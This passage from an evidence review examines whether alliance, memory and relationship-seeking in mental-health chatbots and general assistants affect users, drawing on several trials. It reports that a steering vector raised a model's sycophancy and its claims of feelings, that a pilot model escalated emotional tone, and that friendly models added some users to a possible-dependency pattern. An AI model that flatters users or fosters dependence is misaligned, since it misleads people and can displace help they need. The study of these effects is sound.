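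*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of Wysa with patients waiting for therapy in London. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial had only 76 patients and lost track of 30 of them, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, but it gives no reason to think that Wysa's high alliance scores lead to better results.

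It is also unclear what users are rating. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to treat software as a person. People will even rate their alliance with a book, although a chatbot scored .83 standard deviations higher than self-help reading in one comparison that Malouin-Lachance and colleagues describe, so the questionnaire seems to pick up something about conversation.

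*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two questionnaires written specifically for software. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) has six statements, two each on goals, tasks and bond. The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure has 25, covering bond, partnership, confidence, openness and how much the user takes the initiative. Both fit apps better than a questionnaire about a therapist does, but they too record only the user's side.

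To find out whether alliance predicts benefit, researchers have to compare users of the same chatbot with one another. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Therabot team collected the data to do this but has not explored the link. Outsiders can't easily run their own test because, as of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies (Valley News, 2026).

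### The CanRelax study

Schläpfer and colleagues tested the link themselves with CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. Its chatbot, Lumy, follows fixed rules and coaches users once a week. Users choose from seven exercises and set their own goal every two weeks for how many to practice.

The developers also tried hard to create a bond. Lumy expresses empathy, celebrates achievements, uses the person's nickname and adapts its sessions to earlier ones. It therefore has a simple form of persistent memory, but every user got the same version, so the study can't show what memory contributed.

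The analysis covers 117 adults, mostly women, with an average age of 56. They rated the alliance at week 4 and rated their distress (anxiety and depression) at week 10 on a scale from 0 to 45. Average distress fell from 16.2 at the start to 11.9 at week 10. A randomized trial had already found that the app reduces distress.

The researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are linked after accounting for other factors, in this case distress at the start, age, sex and how much the person had expected the app to help. A negative correlation means that users with a stronger alliance ended up less distressed.

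| Part of the alliance | Average score (1 to 5) | Partial correlation with distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |
| Task agreement | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal agreement | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |

Squaring −0.18 gives about .03, so alliance accounts for about 3% of the variation in later distress that the other factors leave unexplained. The paper reports about 5%, which would require a correlation of about −0.22, the strength of the link between early alliance and outcome in human therapy. The confidence interval around −0.18 is wide enough to include both that value and practically no link.

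Users gave the bond by far the highest score, but it was the part of the alliance least related to their outcomes. Task agreement was the most strongly related, and it scored below the middle of the scale. It is probably more useful for a developer to know that many users were unconvinced by the exercises than that they found Lumy warm, though the averages alone might make that warmth look like the app's great success.

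But the difference between −0.20 and −0.10 is small for a study of 117 people, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Schläpfer and colleagues treat the comparison of the three parts as exploratory. They also worded the goal and task statements to refer to the app and the bond statements to refer to Lumy, so users were rating two different things. The result could mean that goals and tasks matter more than the bond, or just that users' opinions of the app matter more than their opinions of its chatbot.

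A ceiling on the bond scores may also hide an effect. At least a quarter of users gave the bond the maximum score of 5. Some of them may have felt much closer to Lumy than others, but the questionnaire couldn't record these differences, and losing them tends to weaken a correlation. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because bond scores still varied more than goal or task scores.

Schläpfer and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that a strong bond may result from early improvement instead of causing later improvement. Users who improved early would tend to be less distressed at week 10 as well, so if early improvement strengthened the bond, the correlation between bond and distress should be stronger, not weaker.

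Early improvement is a bigger problem for the goal and task results, because the study measured alliance only once, after four weeks of use, and did not adjust for any relief users had already felt. The study also left out 160 people who hadn't supplied enough data. Schläpfer and colleagues think this may have made the link look weaker than it is, since people who disliked the app and got nothing from it were likely to leave.

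### Goals, tasks and bond in other programs

CanRelax alone would be weak evidence, but other digital programs show a similar pattern. Schläpfer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programs in which a human helper supports the user, where task agreement generally predicted results better than the bond did. They also cite two studies of programs without a helper, in which task agreement was the strongest predictor.

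One of those studies followed users of an online program for depression. Alliance at the end of treatment correlated with improvement at .25 among users who had a human guide and .15 among those who didn't. In the unguided group, the correlation came mainly from task agreement. As with ratings made late in human therapy, these figures may partly reflect users' satisfaction with their results.

Another study they cite, also of a program for depression, is especially relevant to assistants that try to be friendly. Adding a human guide raised alliance scores, mainly by strengthening the bond, but only agreement on goals and tasks correlated with a reduction in symptoms.

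Across programs, studies fairly consistently find that agreement on goals and tasks predicts benefit better than the bond does, though the correlations are small and none of the studies randomly assigned users to better or worse agreement. This pattern also fits the findings on obsessive-compulsive disorder, since most of these programs likewise give people something to practice.

The parts of the alliance may also influence each other. Xu and colleagues asked 26 students to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, keep screenshots of moments that affected them, and discuss these in weekly interviews. Eighteen described at least a light bond with one of the chatbots, and they often explained it by talking about the work they did with it. Some liked how Woebot chose a topic and led them through it, while others wanted to set the direction themselves. One student felt "very disregarded" after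 being stuck on a topic Woebot had picked. Students also cared whether the advice and activities were useful.

For these students, a poor fit on goals or tasks could spoil the bond. If that is common, a developer could strengthen the bond by fitting the chatbot's goals and tasks to the user, without having it claim any feelings. But some students also wanted to feel cared for, and one became mildly attached, admitting to missing Woebot after the two weeks ended even though it mostly followed a script.

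### Chatbots that run on language models

Clare, a chatbot that people can text or call, is closer to today's assistants. It runs on a version of the language model Llama and, if users consent, stores information from their conversations for later use. Schäfer and colleagues followed people who had signed up for it on their own initiative. After four weeks, the correlations of alliance with depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety were all between −.20 and .20.

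Only 53 of the 348 people who had actively used Clare were still in the study by then. With so few, a true correlation as strong as the one in CanRelax could easily go undetected. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers compared alliance with symptoms at the same point in time, instead of testing whether alliance predicted later improvement.

People who sent more messages reported a weaker alliance, with correlations between −.28 and −.36. Perhaps users who felt misunderstood had to explain themselves at greater length. A strong early alliance also didn't seem to keep people using the chatbot. Early alliance scores averaged 3.76 for the whole group, 3.20 for those who stayed for four weeks, and 2.91 for the 21 who stayed for eight weeks. These groups are small and unusual, but the results are a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of a good alliance.

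A much larger trial supports the opposite conclusion. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy with a psychologist, or to a waiting list. Kai users ended up about two points less anxious than either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 21. They were also less depressed than the students on the waiting list.

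ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives the link between alliance and engagement (how much students used Kai) as 0.31, the link between engagement and symptoms as −0.58, and the link between alliance and symptoms through engagement as −0.18. The abstract instead gives −0.58 as the link between alliance and symptoms, which would be remarkably strong. The arithmetic supports ReachMD's version, because 0.31 multiplied by −0.58 is about −0.18. So students who felt a stronger alliance used Kai more, and those who used it more improved more. As with the mediation studies in human therapy, this doesn't establish cause, since students who were already feeling better may have been more willing to continue.

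This trial measured alliance with 15 statements about warmth, empathy and professionalism. They are mostly about the bond and the helper's manner, and none covers agreement on goals or tasks. The trial therefore provides some evidence that a friendly manner can help by keeping people involved, but it can't show whether agreement on goals or tasks would have predicted improvement better.

It also shows how little a matching score proves. Students rated Kai as just as warm and professional as the human therapists, according to Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. Yet group therapy did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety, and Kai did. Whatever made the difference, it wasn't the average rating. Shoshani suspects that it was Kai's constant availability. (Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.)

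If alliance works mainly by increasing use, the benefit depends on what the extra use replaces. A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports that very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely, and that this greater use accounted for their larger reductions in anxiety. That is encouraging, but Dolan reports that Kai users also became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. They may have felt they no longer needed it, or Kai may have begun to displace help that some still needed.

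### General assistants

The closest evidence on ordinary assistants comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian survey of 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public, most of whom used ChatGPT. The students averaged 26 and the public 29 on the D-WAI, which runs from 6 to 42, so both averages were a little above the midpoint of 24.

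People with a stronger alliance used the chatbots more often (the correlation was .36 among students and .26 among the public). Among students, they also had longer conversations (.33), but among the public, alliance and conversation length were almost uncorrelated (.03). The survey didn't track symptoms, so it can't show whether the frequent users were better off. Many people, including 79% of the public sample, found the chatbots helpful, but someone can find a conversation helpful and be no better a month later.

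Frequent use could mean that users find the help worth returning to, that familiarity creates a bond, or that some users have become dependent. The correlations are about as strong as those between alliance and dependence among the Dutch outpatients, which is a good reason not to count frequent use as a benefit in itself.

The evidence that alliance predicts improvement comes almost entirely from purpose-built health programs, many of them scripted, and it may not carry over to a general assistant. The bond looks like the part most likely to carry over, because people apparently don't need a sophisticated model to feel one. Users of Lumy, which sends prewritten messages, reported bond scores comparable to those for chatbots that use AI to handle free text. A trial by Campellone et al. (2025) also found that Woebot could switch to generative AI while maintaining its relationship with users.

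CanRelax and a general assistant set goals and tasks differently. CanRelax offers a small set of exercises that specialists chose for a known problem, so a user who agrees to them is agreeing to something sensible. A general assistant has no such program, so the user with a job interview in ten days has to bring the goal, and the assistant has to come up with a suitable task. They could agree enthusiastically on a useless plan, such as memorizing answers word for word, and the user would still give the assistant a high score for goals and tasks.

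## Randomized experiments that switch memory on and off

To find out what memory contributes, researchers have to randomly assign some people an assistant with memory and others one without. Two large trials have done this. In both, people could tell that the assistant knew things about them, but memory had little effect on how much they liked it or how close they felt to it. This is fairly good evidence that memory alone doesn't quickly make people attached to an assistant. It is weaker evidence about memory's effects over months or years, and it is barely relevant to whether memory helps people work toward a goal.

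### A month of daily conversations

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues paid 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished. The researchers independently randomized whether the model had access to the person's previous chats, whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and how strongly the model engaged in relationship-seeking. Because every combination of topic and relationship-seeking included people with and without memory, the researchers could compare everyone who had it with everyone who didn't.

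They controlled relationship-seeking in an unusual way. The obvious method is to write the model an instruction to be warm, but users can undo that. In simulated conversations where the user asked for less friendliness, models with such instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. So the researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one of the layers:

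new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved one more likely. The multiplier λ scales the vector, and each participant got one of five settings from −1 to +1. At +1 the model jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and acts invested in the user, while at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. Simulated requests for a different style barely changed how relationship-seeking it was.

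The dial changes sycophancy as well as friendliness. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Participants experienced a narrower range of λ, but some of the apparent effect of warmth could still be an effect of flattery.

### What memory changed, and what it didn't

Among participants whose model had memory, 84% thought their model was personalized, compared with 33% of the others. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

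Memory also had no detectable effect on users' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection), although the trial could detect quite small effects. Judging by the margins of error for the other treatments, any effect on emotional health was probably no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

Memory did change how people saw the AI. They rated it on a scale from 0 (a tool) to 100 (a friend), and memory moved the average 2.98 points toward friend (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 5.50). It also raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.53 points. Both shifts are small, and most people still saw the AI as a tool. Perhaps people associate being remembered with other minds, so a model that remembers them seems more like a mind, without being any more enjoyable to talk to.

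The consciousness rating concerned people's impressions. Someone can find that an AI seems conscious and still believe that it isn't.

The results on attachment matter most to the debate about dependence. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment in four ways: sadness when conversations ended, feeling understood, reliance (such as acting on the AI's advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions), and comfort with self-disclosure. They chart memory's effect on each measure without printing the individual figures, and describe the effects as mostly null. In an earlier version of the paper, they mention that memory improved some signs of a healthy relationship over time.

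The margins of error show roughly how large an effect the trial could have missed. On the tool-or-friend rating, the margin was 2.5 points for both memory and the choice of topic, so the trial seems to have estimated the two equally well. On the attachment measures, the margin for topic was between 2.1 and 2.4 points, and the margin for memory was probably similar. The trial would almost certainly have detected it if memory had increased sadness by six points, as relationship-seeking did, but it could easily have missed an increase of one or two points.

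A friendly manner may also have masked some of memory's effect. People rated relationship-seeking models about 9 points more personalized, even when the models had no access to earlier chats. If warmth already makes a person feel known, adding real memory will change less. The estimates for memory also average over all five settings of the dial and both topics. Critics worry most about warm models in emotional conversations, and an effect that occurred only in that combination would look much weaker in the average.

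### How relationship-seeking compared

The same trial found much larger effects of relationship-seeking. The table compares friendly models (λ above zero) with reserved ones (λ below zero), emotional topics with political ones, and memory with no memory. The figures are point differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly model | Emotional topics | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
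| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 | No clear effect |
| Helpful | +0.22 (could be chance) | −4.34 | No clear effect |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 | Mostly null across the four attachment measures |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.04 | +1.90 (could be chance) | (as above) |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 | (as above) |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 | (as above) |
| Friend rather than tool | +14.48 | +5.72 | +2.98 |
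| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 | +4.53 |

Relationship-seeking moved people toward seeing the AI as a friend about five times as much as memory did. It also increased their inclination to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points and left them slightly more convinced that AI really is conscious. But they didn't find the relationship-seeking models more helpful, so a developer who wants a useful assistant gains little from relationship-seeking, at least by users' own account.

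Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of about λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the friendliest model. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. Friendliness trended upward over that period, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to about λ = 0.28, already fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects.

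### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this gap between liking and wanting. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model after each conversation, and wanting by how sad people felt each week when conversations ended.

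In the first session, people rated friendly models 11 points more engaging than reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly models a little less engaging and the reserved ones more engaging. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week for everyone, and somewhat faster with the friendly models, while people felt less and less understood.

The paper describes this as liking and wanting diverging, which is a reasonable description of the averages. But the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the daily conversations, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than a craving that built up over the month. Participants had also got used to the friendly models, but still found them more engaging than the others at the end.

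The researchers also looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting went up or down over the month, which gives four profiles. An earlier version of the paper gives these shares:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing engagement | Up | Up | 44.8% |
| Growing disengagement | Down | Down | 19.1% |
| Satisfied without wanting more | Up | Down | 12.7% |
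| Possible dependency | Down | Up | 23.4% |

The paper then asks how much a friendly model adds to the number of people in the last row, and expresses the answer as a number needed to harm. Doctors use this figure for side effects. It is the number of people who must take a drug for one more person to suffer the side effect than would have otherwise:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

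Compared with reserved models, friendly models added about one person to the possible-dependency group for every 23 users, or roughly 4 in every 100. If 21 out of 100 people showed the pattern with a reserved model, about 25 would show it with a friendly one. Most of those 25 would have shown it anyway, so the model's manner accounts for only a small part of the pattern.

When friendly models discussing emotional topics are compared with reserved models discussing politics, the number is 11, or about 9 extra people in every 100. The earlier version gave 20 and 12, so the figures depend somewhat on the analysis. For a product with a hundred million users, even 4 in 100 would be 4 million people.

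But "harm" is a strong word for what these people experienced. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes someone whose liking fell slightly and sadness rose slightly. The trend in wanting is based on only four weekly ratings. The earlier version also compared the size of the gap between the two trends and found clear differences between the companionship conditions and the others, so tiny changes don't fully explain the pattern. Still, the pattern alone doesn't show dependence as defined at the start of this report. The researchers also paid these people to come back every day, so it's hard to tell whether they would have kept coming without pay.

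There is no number needed to harm for memory, because the tests covered only friendliness, topic and the two together. The figures of 23 and 11 therefore don't measure the risk of giving an assistant memory.

One measure was based on behavior rather than self-reported feelings. At the end, participants could spend a few more minutes saying goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 points against 36). In a separate study, 28% of people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier, said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly models, but people with the coldest model also said goodbye quite often, perhaps out of curiosity, and many of them felt worse afterwards.

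### Mood and wellbeing over the month

Friendly models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.9 points more than reserved ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the friendly models had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, though a month may be too short for lasting benefits to appear.

Talking about emotional topics was slightly worse for emotional health than talking about politics, by about .09 standard deviations, but the emotional conversations probably didn't do damage. People who discussed feelings every day were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics every day were better off. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an opportunity cost. The comparison with people who had only one conversation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one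 conversation or a month of them.

Some people reacted more strongly whichever model they used. Heavy users of AI reported 11 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interest in future AI companionship. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but were more interested in future companionship. The researchers tested whether such groups were especially sensitive to the combination of a friendly model and emotional topics, but none of the 104 tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trial therefore doesn't show that relationship-seeking is dangerous only for a small group of vulnerable people.

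### Five days of advice about relationships

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory as its main treatment, whereas the British trial had tested it as a secondary one. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells an assistant with memory, but they registered their main predictions and analyses in advance, which limits their ability to pick convenient results.

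The analysis covers 992 people who talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions:

- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of all earlier conversations. Each night, a language model updated this summary with detailed facts about the user and a neutral account of what they had discussed.
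- The survey version received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone had completed beforehand, covering personality, recent life events, values, hobbies and much else.

The survey version lets researchers separate knowing a lot about someone from remembering what they said yesterday, although the two usually go together in commercial products.

Participants rated their closeness to the AI by picking one of seven pictures of two circles, labeled as themselves and the AI, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. Average closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. People felt closer to the AI with each session whether or not it remembered them, as closeness rose by .15 points per session in all three groups.

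Memory also made no clear difference to how much people liked the chatbot, how competent, useful, appropriate or creepy they found it, or whether they regretted what they had shared. As in the British trial, people did notice the personalization, and they rated both personalized versions as considerably more personalized than the control.

### How large an effect on closeness could have escaped

The published difference in closeness between memory and control was .025 points, with a z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of .193. The standard error is therefore .025 ÷ .193, or about .13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.23 to +.28 points, so the trial could have missed an effect anywhere in that range.

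The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect as small as 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Whether the interval excludes an effect of that size depends on which standard deviation is used. The researchers divided by how much a person's ratings vary around that person's own trend, about 0.79 points. This puts the upper end of the interval at d = 0.35, so the trial can't quite rule out an effect of 0.30. The more usual choice is the variation between people, which the standard errors imply is about 1.7 points. This puts the upper end at only about 0.17.

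The second comparison is more useful for judging whether memory matters in practice. At most, memory seems to have moved people by a little over a quarter of one step on a seven-step scale. Everyone moved about twice that far in five days simply by continuing to talk. (The trial was also slightly smaller than planned, with 992 people instead of 1,140, but that makes little difference to these figures.)

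Averages over all five days slightly understate any effect of memory, though, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. A better test is how fast closeness grew, which was .03 points per session faster with memory, with an interval from about −.03 to +.09. At the top of that range, memory would speed up the growth of closeness by 60%. That would still add less than half a point over five days, so the trial is good evidence against a large effect in the first week. The difference could become substantial over fifty conversations if it continued at the same rate, but nobody knows whether it would, and the trial is poor evidence about the first year.

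### How the instructions held memory back

The assistant in this trial had to introduce the day's topic neutrally, without referring to earlier conversations. After that it could use personal details to shape its suggestions, but it was supposed to do so subtly and never say that it had a summary. It therefore rarely asked participants how things had gone, as an old acquaintance would. An assistant that does might have a bigger effect on closeness, for better or worse.

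It is also unclear whether all three versions of the assistant had the same instruction about emotional tone. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model sometimes escalate the emotional tone of a conversation. They then told it to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophizing, projecting feelings onto the user, or raising the intensity. The paper describes this as a change for all groups, but the instruction is printed only in the prompts for the two personalized versions. If the control version lacked it, the trial compared a calmer assistant with memory to a less restrained one without it, and the restraint could have canceled out some of memory's effect. If all three versions had it, the comparison is fair, but the results apply only to assistants told to restrain their emotional tone.

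The first day is a useful check on all this because the memory version had instructions to personalize but no memories yet. Participants in that group were nonetheless less willing to act on the AI's advice than the control group, by .34 points on a seven-point scale. The survey group showed a similar gap of .39 points.

The paper suggests that people may have disliked an assistant that seemed to know them before they had built any rapport. That could explain the survey group's results, but not the memory group's, because their assistant knew nothing about them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the different instructions may be responsible. A model told to avoid generic answers but given no information about the user might well give slightly odd advice.

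The instructions could also explain any steady difference between the memory and control groups in the other results. A difference that grows as memories accumulate is much better evidence that memory has an effect.

### Telling the assistant more

Self-disclosure was the only outcome to show such a difference. A language model counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, including feelings, opinions, experiences and facts. The count rose by .156 per session in the control group and by .096 more than that with memory, or about 60% faster. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

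Participants whose assistant had memory shared more, but they didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the other participants did. They may not have noticed that they were sharing more, or the extra disclosures may have been fairly ordinary. A count of disclosures can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, someone who mentions that their sister lives nearby and that they prefer texting to calling has made two disclosures without saying anything intimate.

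This result is plausible but not firm. It came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the many outcomes examined, and the difference in average counts (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) narrowly missed statistical significance. If it holds up, the effect could matter over longer periods, because anything a person discloses can go into the next summary, which could in turn lead to more disclosure. That would clearly raise privacy concerns, even if nobody became more attached.

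### Accepting suggestions

On the last day, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and earned a bonus for each one that was physically possible. They could open a box of 20 AI suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Accepting the impossible suggestions would be a sign of relying on the AI too much.

Memory made no clear difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted. With memory on, they accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions on average (d = 0.17), or about one extra for every two people. This looks like a benefit at first, since taking good advice isn't a fault.

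However, the estimate for impossible suggestions was .12, with an interval from roughly −.27 to +.51, so memory could have increased acceptance of both kinds equally. The result is also exploratory, and the survey group, which shared most of the same instructions, moved in the same direction. One of the task's supposedly impossible uses, a compass needle, is possible if the paperclip is magnetized. Listing uses for a paperclip is also very different from deciding whether to confront a friend, where the assistant's knowledge of the user might make its advice much more persuasive.

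### Turning to other people for advice

Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking various people, and an AI chatbot, for advice on personal issues. By the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. Comfort with acquaintances, friends and experts such as therapists fell in the control and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group.

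The fall also occurred without memory, so memory doesn't seem to have caused it. It's unclear why the survey group escaped it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that draws on a large file of personal data feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and is easier to substitute for one. That doesn't explain the control group, whose assistant recalled nothing and still had the same effect. The evidence for the survey group's advantage is also thin, since the result for experts held up after correction but the result for friends narrowly missed significance.

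The trial also can't show that talking to an AI caused the fall, because every group talked to one. Participants spent the week thinking about people who drained them or had hurt them, which could easily have made them less keen to confide in others. A group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the topics.

The groups also became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from AI. People with memory ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice or emotional care from AI than the control group, which is the opposite of what critics would predict. The survey group was also less accepting of seeking advice, so the shared instructions may be the reason. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the British finding that memory makes an AI seem more like a friend, because people can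 feel that way about their own assistant without thinking that others should rely on one.

### Memory for goals and tasks

Neither trial used the WAI or measured agreement on goals and tasks. They mainly measured memory's effects on the bond, the part of the alliance that predicted benefit least well in therapy apps. Their closest measures of the rest of the alliance were ratings of how helpful or useful the assistant was, and memory didn't improve those ratings.

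That counts slightly against the hope that memory makes assistants better at their work. But memory had little use in the advice trial because the topic changed every day, from what makes a relationship healthy to how people show affection, then to boundaries and forgiveness. What people had said earlier had an obvious use only in the last session, when they planned a difficult conversation. The user with a job interview in ten days, by contrast, needs the assistant to know which question they practiced yesterday and where they got stuck. A trial of that kind of memory would have to give people a goal that takes more than one conversation to reach.

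Newer studies haven't filled this gap. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 students through ten daily voice conversations with the same agent. Its design can trace how disclosure and a sense of being remembered develop together, but it can't establish what memory adds.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field trial of a chatbot for managing stress, comes closer. It compared a chatbot that remembered measurements from a wearable sensor with one that didn't. Both received summaries of past chats, so the trial didn't test the effect of remembering conversations. People whose chatbot had the sensor data wrote more about their bodies (d = 0.56), but not significantly more about distress or emotions. About 41% of them praised the memory or the use of their data, but they rated the recommendations about the same as the other group did. This suggests that what a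 chatbot remembers can steer a conversation toward particular subjects without making it more emotional.

Participants in both groups complained that the chatbot forgot earlier conversations, even though it had summaries of them. One person without the sensor data wanted the chatbot to look back over past conversations for patterns of stress they could discuss, which is a request for help with the task.

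## Randomized experiments on repeated and emotional use

Memory could also affect users indirectly, by bringing them back more often, drawing them into more personal subjects or making the assistant agree with them more. Any of these changes could do good or harm. Several randomized experiments help estimate their effects, but none compared an assistant that remembered past conversations with one that didn't.

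### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the longest of these trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analyzed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice), but did not vary memory.

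Neither the type of conversation nor the mode had a detectable effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic AI use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The finding about heavy use is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The researchers set a daily minimum, and people decided how far to exceed it. Long conversations may have made some people lonelier, or people may have talked longer because they were already lonely. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more appealing reported more dependence, and that link is just as hard to interpret. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as an hour or five minutes a day.

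The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If a month of ChatGPT had made everyone slightly lonelier, comparing the nine groups would not have shown it. The lack of differences between groups is therefore evidence about the effects of voices and topics, but not about whether daily use is safe.

### Preferences for AI or human support

A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same data to look at a different outcome. It reports whether participants would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. Participants could say yes to both.

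| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The non-personal group serves as a useful comparison. These people talked to the same chatbot for the same month, and their preferences hardly moved, so familiarity with ChatGPT doesn't explain the shift in the other groups. What people talked about seems to matter. (The drop in choosing a human was clearly larger than in the non-personal group only for people assigned personal conversations.)

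However, the groups already differed before the first conversation, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. More likely, people who disliked confiding in AI dropped out of the personal group. The trial enrolled 2,539 people and lost or excluded more than 1,500, many of them for skipping daily conversations or surveys. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps, but dropout on this scale makes the comparison weaker than a randomized one should be.

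People can also state a preference without acting on it. The type of conversation had no detectable effect on how much people socialized, and nearly three-quarters of the personal-conversation group would still choose a human.

The researchers also used language models to code 13 behaviors in the conversations. Nearly all predicted a preference for AI at the end, and the strongest predictor was the AI's validation of people's feelings. Each additional standard deviation of validation was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing AI. Only the AI's requests for personal information predicted nothing. This is mildly reassuring about memory, since an assistant can gather material for its notes by asking questions. But people who already wanted to confide in AI may have prompted more validation, so these correlations don't show that validation changed anyone's preference.

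### Support that people hadn't chosen

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on single conversations, where memory could play no part. People recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which one. The main analysis covers 944 people.

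Participants who asked for AI and got it rated their conversations as more empathic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got AI did not, although they were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases, so the difference lay in how people received them. Satisfaction surveys of any assistant may therefore mislead, because nearly everyone who answers them has chosen to use it.

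Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The paper takes this as evidence that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. It is right about the direction of the effect, since even among people who had wanted a human, those who got AI were more likely to pick AI next time than those who got a human.

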